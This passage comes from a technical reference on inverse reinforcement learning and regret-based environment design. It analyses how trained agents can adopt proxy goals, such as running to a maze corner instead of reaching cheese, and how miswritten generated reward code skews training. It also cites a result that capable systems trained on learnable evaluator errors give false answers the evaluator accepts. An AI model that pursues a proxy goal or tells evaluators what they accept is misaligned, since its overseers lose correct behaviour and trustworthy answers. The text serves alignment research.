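An observer who has watched for long enough knows $\pi$ and the transition probabilities $T$, but not $v$. Cao and colleagues prove that *any* choice of $v$ gives a reward that explains the policy, so observing one world with $n$ states leaves $n$ numbers undetermined. The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping with the sign reversed, so this is the same ambiguity as in the corridor example. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the one-world result beyond finite sets of states and actions.

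Now add a second world with the same states, actions and reward but different transitions. The formula holds in both worlds with the same left-hand side, so subtracting one from the other removes the reward:

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_2(a \mid s)} = v_2(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)\,v_2(s') - v_1(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s').$$

The observer knows the left-hand side of each equation. With $k$ actions there are $nk$ equations, one for each state and action, and only $2n$ unknowns, so two actions can be enough. One constant always remains undetermined, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change behaviour.

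Having enough equations does not help if they repeat one another, as they would if the two worlds were identical. The condition that Cao and colleagues need is that the equation

$$w_1(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\,w_1(s') = w_2(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)\,w_2(s')$$

can hold for all states and actions only if $w_1$ or $w_2$ is constant. In other words, no shaping term in one world may be able to pass for a shaping term in the other. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. They write the coefficients of the unknown values as a matrix, and the two worlds determine the reward up to a constant exactly when its rank is $2n - 1$. For three worlds the rank must be $3n - 1$.

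They also prove that no number of worlds can determine the reward if, in all of them, part of the state, such as the weather, depends only on its own past. The agent cannot influence the weather, so a bonus for sunny days would never show in the agent's behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless until someone builds a world in which the agent can change the weather. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features can help, because it leaves fewer numbers to find.

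Two assumptions limit the theorem. First, the observer must know the policies and transition probabilities accurately. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in these can make the recovered reward badly wrong when the equations are nearly redundant. Second, the reward must depend only on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues show that if a learned reward may also depend on the next state, it can fit one training environment perfectly and still have any average value for each action whose outcomes differ in a new environment.

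### When every world has its own reward

The subtraction works only because both worlds have the same reward. The following extension, which is original to this reference, gives each world $i$ its own reward $r_i$, as a generator may do. The formula becomes

$$r_i(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_i(a \mid s) + v_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T_i(s' \mid s,a)\,v_i(s').$$

Each new world still adds $nk$ equations, but it also adds $nk$ unknown rewards and $n$ unknown values, which is $n$ more unknowns than equations. The table counts equations and unknowns for worlds with ten states and four actions.

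| Worlds | Equations | Unknowns if all worlds share one reward | Unknowns if each has its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| 10 | 400 | 140 | 500 |

One world gives fewer equations than unknowns. Adding a second world gives more equations than unknowns, but only if both worlds share the same reward. If each world has its own reward, every added world brings ten more unknowns than equations.

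An observer of generated environments can read each reward program $r_i$ without watching any behaviour, but the programs do not identify the intended goal $R^*$. If each program is that goal plus an error, $r_i = R^* + e_i$, then any $R^*$ fits all of them, because the errors can make up the difference.

Attaching each level's program to the state, as in the formal model, doesn't make the theorem apply either. The program is then a part of the state that the agent cannot influence, so the negative result of Rolland and colleagues applies instead. If the same program ran in two suitably different worlds, an observer could infer from behaviour only the reward function that the code defines, up to a constant.

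### Assumptions that bring the goal back

Something has to limit how the rewards can differ, and the simplest limit is that few of them are wrong. Suppose that at most $b$ of $N$ worlds have the wrong reward, and that any two worlds would be enough to determine a reward they shared. If two candidate goals each explain the behaviour in at least $N - b$ worlds, both explain it in at least $N - 2b$ worlds. When $N - 2b$ is at least 2, the candidates must be the same goal, up to a constant. With ten worlds, the goal can therefore still be determined when four rewards are wrong, even if all four are wrong in the same way.

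In the cheese mazes, only separating levels distinguish the two goals, so the wrong programs have to be a minority among those levels. This is the condition $q < 0.5$ from the formal model.

If nobody can bound the number of errors, independent errors can give similar protection. When each program in a separating maze has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of 11 independent programs are wrong is only about 0.03%. Programs written from the same reading of the request lose this protection because their errors are not independent.

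Varying the reward between tasks helps to identify a common goal if the observer knows the variations, but makes it harder if they are unknown. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) split the reward in each task into an unknown part that never changes, such as the principles of good driving, and a known part specific to the task, such as a reward for parking. An experimenter who can choose the known part needs only one world, and can find the unknown reward for a state by raising or lowering the known reward for staying there until the agent changes its choice.

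If the tasks instead arrive in an arbitrary order, Amin and colleagues can no longer guarantee finding the common part. They can still limit the number of serious mistakes the agent makes before it has learned enough from corrections. This limit grows as $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of unknown quantities and $\epsilon$ is the loss that counts as serious. Applying this approach to a generator would require someone to say which part of each program belongs to the task and which part is an error.

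Other assumptions supply the missing equations more directly. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) recovers a separate reward for each of many agents in one environment, with no goal common to them all. The method assumes that a certain weighted average of the rewards for the actions in each state is already known, which adds exactly the $n$ equations missing for each agent. It also assumes that the agents' policies are combinations of a few common patterns, which reduces the data needed from each agent.

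*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies a single world with the same shortage of equations, because the reward can change at every time step. It gives an exact algorithm for finding the explanation with the fewest changes. The equivalent for a generator would be to look for the one reward that explains the most levels. This rule is sensible if mistakes are rare and scattered, but if the generator usually misreads the request, the rule will select the misreading.

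### What an observer can infer and what a network learns

The theorems show what an observer could conclude from ideal behaviour, but not which goal a trained network ends up with. They assume an agent that already maximises some reward, and a network may contain nothing that corresponds to a reward function.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a property of the training itself. Their paper is about training AI systems to answer questions honestly, but the definition is general. Let $U$ be the training objective, $\tilde U$ some other goal, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of distributions available for training. There is *goal-environment ambiguity* between the two goals if, for every distribution $\sigma$ in $\mathcal{S}$,

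$$\arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U] = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde U],$$

so that exactly the same policies are best for both. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method which might produce any agent that is optimal in training may then produce one that pursues $\tilde U$ elsewhere, with very poor results by the standard of $U$. The word "may" matters. Something about the network or the learning algorithm could still favour the right goal, but the rewards do not.

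Training can be ambiguous in this sense even when an observer could identify the reward. The observer in Cao and colleagues' theorem sees a noisy agent and infers how bad lava is from the agent's mistakes. The definition of ambiguity compares only the best policies, and if these always avoid lava in training, they are the same whether the penalty for lava is mild or severe. In a new world where the only short route crosses lava, the best policy takes that route under the mild penalty and avoids it under the severe one.

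Removing the ambiguity does not guarantee the right goal either. A single maze that separates the cheese from the corner removes the ambiguity between them, but if such mazes are rare, training may still produce a mouse that runs to the corner. Some of the agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on the true goal alone still competently pursued the proxy goal in levels that distinguish the two.

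When a generator writes the reward code, removing the ambiguity can even be harmful. Let $U$ be the reward the code gives. In the earlier example with $q = 0.1$, a mouse that cannot see the code does best by always going to the cheese, whether its goal is to maximize $U$ or to reach the cheese. Training is therefore ambiguous between the two goals. This ambiguity is useful because training could still produce the intended goal.

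If the mouse can read the code, or can guess from the layout which programs are wrong, the ambiguity disappears and training favours the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result for question-answering systems. If the evaluator's mistakes in training are learnable, every fully capable agent gives the answers the evaluator would accept, including the false ones.

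## Whether regret-based training still protects against the wrong goal

Regret-based training searches for levels where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible, so it should find the rare separating mazes, where the cheese is away from the corner, and train on them often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this training prevents goal misgeneralization, and in most of their experiments regret-based training did much better than random sampling. Both results depend on the reward being correct in the mazes the search selects. Reward code written by a language model may be wrong in those mazes, and the search can then do harm.

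### Two theorems about near-optimal training

The theorems use two distributions over levels, one for training and one for deployment. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so the theorems cover every policy within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of it.

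The first theorem is about average return, with returns between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) - \varepsilon$$

and

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \beta C.$$

To prove this, take a policy that pursues the proxy goal optimally in every level and loses more than $C$ in the distinguishing levels. In training it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels. Training may therefore end with a mouse that always runs to the corner. This outcome isn't guaranteed, because the network or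 the learning algorithm might happen to favour the cheese.

The second theorem is about worst-case regret. An adversary chooses the distribution of levels after seeing the policy, and training looks for the policy that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a true return in deployment within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. This holds because the policy observes which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them, and the minimum is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution, including the deployment distribution.

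This guarantee does not depend on the share $\alpha$, because the adversary can put all its weight on a level that random sampling would almost never produce. If the adversary comes only within $\eta$ of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \eta$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every possible distribution must be one of these near-minimax policies.

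### Experiments with mice, dishes and chests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three tasks in 13-by-13 mazes. The first was the task with the cheese usually in the corner. In the second, the proxy goal was a dish that shared a square with the cheese in most training mazes. The mouse's input marked the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn. In the third, the mouse earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense. The distinguishing mazes had ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that kept collecting keys wasted time.

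The experiments compared random sampling with two regret-based methods. *Robust prioritized level replay* keeps a store of 4,096 levels, trains only on those, and replaces the ones with low regret as it samples new levels. *ACCEL* does the same but also adds altered copies of stored levels, for example with a wall moved. In the main experiments the alterations never moved the cheese, so they could produce variants of distinguishing mazes but could not turn other mazes into distinguishing ones.

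Each method ran with two measures of regret. The practical one subtracts the agent's current average return from the best return it has achieved in that level. The exact one uses a graph algorithm to compute the best possible return.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

| Task | Share at which random sampling succeeds | Regret-based training |
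|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeds at 1%, and some succeed at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Succeeds at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Succeeds at lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL with the practical measure does worse than random sampling |

When 1% of mazes in the corner task were distinguishing, random sampling trained mice to run to the corner, while every regret-based method trained them to go for the cheese. The failures were goal misgeneralization, since the corner-seeking mice did well in ordinary mazes and reliably reached the corner in distinguishing ones. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded on all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

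Training longer with random sampling was a poor substitute for searching. On the dish task with a share of 0.1%, random sampling gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The method failed when the sampler produced no distinguishing mazes and ACCEL's alterations could not create any. When the alterations could put the cheese anywhere, it succeeded even though the sampler still produced none. In the chest task, the problem was how regret was estimated. With only three chests in a maze, the mouse rarely gets a high return by chance, so its best return so far is a poor estimate of the highest possible return, and the mazes it most needs to train on appear to have little regret.

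### The reliable-reward assumption

All these experiments used one correct reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they rely on "a reliable reward signal in favor of the true goal" in every distinguishing level. Since real rewards may be wrong in those levels, they propose that future methods "treat the true goal as underspecified in rare, distinguishing levels" while still encouraging safe behaviour.

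It is natural to drop the assumption when a generator writes new code for every maze. The analysis below is original to this reference and uses the four kinds of level from the formal model. As before, a fraction $\alpha = 0.01$ of the mazes are separating, and the code is miswritten in a fraction $q = 0.1$ of those. The adversary now chooses a complete level, including its reward code, which the mouse cannot see. The adversary measures regret by that code because training provides no other way to measure it.

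Let $m$ be the probability that the mouse goes to the cheese in a separating maze. Its regret is $1-m$ if the code rewards the cheese and $m$ if the code rewards the corner. Its worst-case regret is the larger of the two, which is smallest when $m = 1/2$.

| Behaviour in separating mazes | Average return over all mazes | Worst-case regret | Separating mazes where it reaches the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
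| Always goes to the cheese | 0.999 | 1 | 100% |
| Goes to each place half the time | 0.995 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Always goes to the corner | 0.991 | 1 | 0% |

Maximising average return still favours a mouse that goes to the cheese, but minimising worst-case regret favours one that tosses a coin. The regret result doesn't depend on $q$, provided at least one maze with miswritten reward code looks identical to a correct one.

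A mouse that always goes to the cheese has no regret in any correctly scored maze. Its regret is 1 in the one maze in a thousand whose code rewards the corner, so the adversary trains it only on mazes of that kind. The mouse learns to visit the corner more often. Once it does so more than half the time, the correctly scored mazes have the higher regret and the adversary switches to them. The two balance when the adversary picks each kind of maze half the time. By then the adversary has raised the share of separating mazes from 1% to 100%, as intended, but it has also raised the share of those mazes with miswritten code from 10% to 50%.

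Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) point out in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that randomising is a normal way to limit regret when several models are possible. They consider lists of models that differ in both costs and transitions, and show that letting an adversary switch models at every step overstates the regret, which can make the policy too cautious. Letting the adversary combine any layout with any reward program would have a similar effect. If the generator writes faulty code only for mazes with red walls, the adversary should have to choose layout and code as a pair. Otherwise the mouse would randomise in every separating maze.

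### What remains of the guarantee

The second theorem does not apply to this mouse, because it assumes that the policy can see the whole level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker version for agents that cannot. Its bound is $\varepsilon$ plus the gap between the lowest worst-case regret such an agent can achieve and the lowest regret it could achieve in deployment. Here the lowest worst-case regret is 1/2. The lowest deployment regret is 0 if every deployment maze has correct code and the cheese elsewhere, since a mouse could always go to the cheese. The guarantee is then only that the mouse's return is within $1/2 + \varepsilon$ of the best. It cannot be stronger in this case, because the coin-tossing mouse earns 1/2 where 1 is possible.

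If the mouse can read the code, the original theorem applies in full, but to the wrong goal. Each level's code takes the place of the true goal, and "go to the cheese" becomes a proxy goal that agrees with it in 999 mazes out of 1,000. The distinguishing levels are now the ones with miswritten code. Ordinary training could leave a mouse that always goes to the cheese, because ignoring the miswritten code lowers its average return by only 0.001. Regret-based training would search out those mazes until the mouse obeyed the code in all of them, and so would remove its good habit of ignoring rare mistakes.

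Poor estimates of regret offer some accidental protection. Suppose the reward code for a maze mistakenly rewards the corner instead of the cheese, and the mouse has always gone to the cheese. It has received no reward there, so the best return so far is 0 and the practical measure of regret is also 0. The search passes over the maze unless the mouse has wandered into the corner, as it probably would early in training. With an exact solver for the reward code, the search would find the maze at once. Better estimates of regret gave better protection against the wrong goal when the rewards were correct, but when rewards are miswritten they also help the search find mistakes to train on.

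### Code that pays in larger numbers

So far every program has paid 1 for success. Suppose instead that the miswritten programs pay $K$ and the correct ones still pay 1. The mouse's regret is $Km$ in a miswritten separating maze and $1-m$ in a correct one. Setting these equal gives

$$m = \frac{1}{1+K}.$$

| Payment in miswritten mazes | How often the minimax-regret mouse goes to the cheese | Best choice for average return ($q = 0.1$) |
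|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Always the cheese |
| 4 | 20% | Always the cheese |
| 20 | About 5% | Always the corner |

A large $K$ distorts average return too, but in this example only once it exceeds 9, whereas any increase in $K$ affects regret. At $K = 4$, the adversary keeps choosing miswritten mazes until the mouse goes to the cheese only one time in five.

Larger reward values can also draw the search away from levels that have nothing wrong with them. Beukman and colleagues demonstrate this with a game of 64 levers, where the right lever gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −1. In some levels the agent can see which lever is right, while in others it cannot, and the rewards and penalties are ten times as large. An agent that has to guess averages about −9.7 where the best possible return is 10, so its regret is about 19.7, and learning cannot reduce it. In the levels with a visible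 answer, regret cannot exceed 2. The search therefore trained the agent almost entirely on levels where it had to guess, and the agent failed even when it could see the right lever.

This can happen without a ten-to-one difference in rewards. In Beukman and colleagues' experiment, T-shaped mazes, where the agent cannot tell which way to turn, have a regret of 1, while ordinary mazes have at most 0.9. Because of that small difference, the search chose T-shaped mazes almost every time, and the agent did poorly in ordinary ones.

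Dividing each level's return by the highest return achievable on that level, as the XLand researchers did when scoring their agents, would remove the differences in scale. In the cheese example, this brings $K$ back to 1, so the mouse goes to the cheese half the time instead of a fifth of the time, but it doesn't change which place the code rewards.

### Refined minimax regret

The lever game shows more generally that once some regret cannot be removed, minimax regret gives no reason to improve any level where regret is already lower. A mouse that tosses a coin in separating mazes could also get lost in 40% of the ordinary ones without raising its worst-case regret of 1/2.

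Beukman and colleagues refine the objective to prevent this. Their method solves the usual game between agent and adversary, then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary chose. It removes those levels and solves the game again on the rest, repeating until no levels remain, though in practice it stops after a few rounds. The worst-case guarantee from the first round still holds because later rounds change only what the agent does in situations that look different from those already fixed.

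In the lever game, agents trained with the refined method guessed as well as those trained with ordinary regret-based training when the answer was hidden, and chose perfectly when it was visible. The researchers also trained simulated robots to walk forward with disturbed movements on some levels and to guess a hidden action for a large reward or penalty on others. On undisturbed walking, a four-legged "ant" scored 257 with the refined method and −50 with the ordinary one.

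Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest this refinement to remedy their weaker guarantee, but it only partly helps with miswritten rewards. It would teach the mouse to find its way through ordinary mazes, and to go to the cheese in any recognisable layout whose code is always correct. In layouts where some programs reward the cheese and others the corner, the first round settles on the coin toss and later rounds preserve it, because the method has no information about which programs are mistakes. The method also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier set of levels. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this in their small environments, but it would be hard to determine in a large one.

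### Redrawing the reward code

A search can look for unusual layouts without also looking for unusual code. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) studies the same difficulty with facts about the world that an agent cannot observe, such as the invisible ice that occasionally forms on roads. A search for difficult roads may show a self-driving car so much ice that it learns to drive very slowly even in fine weather.

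The simplest correction, called *naive grounding*, lets the adversary choose everything about the level except the hidden fact, which takes each value as often as it does in reality. In the test game, the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is right in each level, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is right 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3 when right, while the banana gives 10, so always choosing the banana is best, with an average reward of 3.0 against 2.1. Ordinary regret-based training did worst, because the adversary kept switching which fruit was right. With naive grounding, the agent learned to cross more rooms and settled on the banana.

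Under naive grounding, the adversary picks the mouse's maze layout and the generator writes a new reward program for it each time. If the share of miswritten code, $q$, stays at 0.1, the adversary can make every training maze separating, which raises the cheese policy's advantage in average return from 0.008 to $1 - 2q = 0.8$. This keeps the main benefit of the search and avoids the coin toss.

Redrawing the reward program protects against the wrong goal only if most programs for each layout are correct. Let $q$ be the probability that a program for a given layout is wrong. Measured against the best policy that can't see the code, the cheese policy has no regret where $q$ is below one half and a regret of $2q - 1$ where $q$ is above it. The adversary will therefore look for layouts where the generator is usually wrong. The generator must also return to the request before writing each new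 program, because if it works from a description that already contains the misreading, every redraw will repeat the mistake.

Grounding doesn't correct for the scale of rewards either. The agent in the fruit game was right to choose the banana because it gave a larger reward, even though it was the correct fruit only 30% of the time. If the apple had been the intended goal and the banana's larger reward a mistake in the code, the same training would still have taught the agent to choose the banana.

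Jiang and colleagues also developed a method for hidden facts that affect the whole episode. The adversary can choose icy roads, but the method calculates each reward and next position in a second simulator, where it redraws the ice according to what the agent could reasonably believe. On Formula 1 tracks with ice on 40% of the surface, cars trained this way scored 195 on average, against 95 for random sampling and 43 for ordinary regret-based training. Cars encountered less ice under ordinary regret-based training than under random sampling, because ice-free tracks allow higher returns and therefore more regret. For a reward that arrives only at the end of an episode, such as the mouse's, this method gives the same result as naive grounding.

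The correction requires knowing how often the hidden fact occurs in reality. For ice, weather records provide that frequency. For reward code, a generator can supply any number of samples, but they show only how often it writes each program, not which program is right.

### Holding the reward fixed

Another way is to choose one reward program before training and let the adversary vary only the world. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments work this way, so their guarantee applies again, but to whatever goal the program rewards. If the program is correct, the mouse learns to go to the cheese wherever it is, but if it is miswritten, the adversary finds mazes where the mouse still goes to the cheese, and training in them teaches the mouse to stop.

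If the program is drawn at random from the generator's code for separating mazes, the chance of the bad outcome is $q$, or 10%. That is riskier than averaging over many programs, but people can examine one program closely, and here one separating maze would expose the mistake. The approach suits a single task. Where tasks must vary, ATLAS keeps most of the benefit by letting the search choose among tasks that the agent can read and that the software scores exactly as written.

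The search could also help people find mistakes. Suppose a mouse reliably goes to the cheese, and of 100,000 generated mazes, 1,000 are separating and 100 have code that rewards the corner. If an exact solver ranks the mazes by regret, the 100 miswritten ones come first. A random sample of 100 mazes would contain one of them about a tenth of the time. It may therefore be most useful to show a high-regret maze to a person before training on it. This requires an agent that already pursues the right goal fairly well and a person with time to check the mazes.

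### Preparing for several rewards

Training can also postpone the choice of reward. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, first train a *world model*, a network that predicts what each action will lead to, without using any reward. When a reward function arrives later, they train a policy inside the model. Their aim is a world model $W$ that solves

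$$\min_{W}\,\max_{\theta,\,R}\ \text{regret of the policy trained in } W \text{ for reward } R,$$

where $\theta$ ranges over environments and $R$ over all reward functions with values between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't have to compromise between the cheese and the corner, because it will know the reward before it acts.

They prove that this regret is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

times the model's expected prediction error in the worst environment, under a policy that explores wherever the model is least accurate. This bound is loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 39,600 and no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only for prediction errors below about 0.0025. It does suggest a practical rule, which is to collect more data in environments where the model predicts badly. Their system, WAKER, estimates the error from the disagreement among several copies of the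 prediction network. On a block-sorting task, policies from its world models averaged 0.71 in the worst tenth of test environments, compared with 0.40 when the system sampled environments at random.

WAKER's search doesn't use a reward program, so it can't be misled by one. But it may not favor mazes that distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, because moving the cheese changes which goal a policy should pursue without making the maze much harder to predict. Once the reward is available, WAKER learns to predict it from the data collected earlier. If the cheese was in the corner in nearly all those mazes, the predictor could fail to distinguish the two, and the original problem would return at this last step.

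*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) describes an algorithm, KAPS, for situations where the true world and reward become known shortly before the agent acts, but people can prepare and approve only a few policies in advance. Given a list of possible models, KAPS finds the $k$ policies that minimise worst-case regret when the best of them can be chosen once the true model is known. In tests on six kinds of problem, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, and in two of the six it eliminated regret.

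KAPS considers only policies that never randomise, so in the cheese example a single policy has a worst-case regret of 1 whether it favours the cheese or the corner. Adding a second policy reduces this to 0, because one mouse can go to the cheese and the other to the corner. Finding the best set is hard in general, even for $k = 1$, and the largest test problems had about 500 states or 100 models, far fewer than a generator would produce. But many generated programs may differ only in detail and lead to one of a few behaviours. Someone would still have to choose between the two mice, which they could do by watching both in a maze where the cheese is away from the corner.
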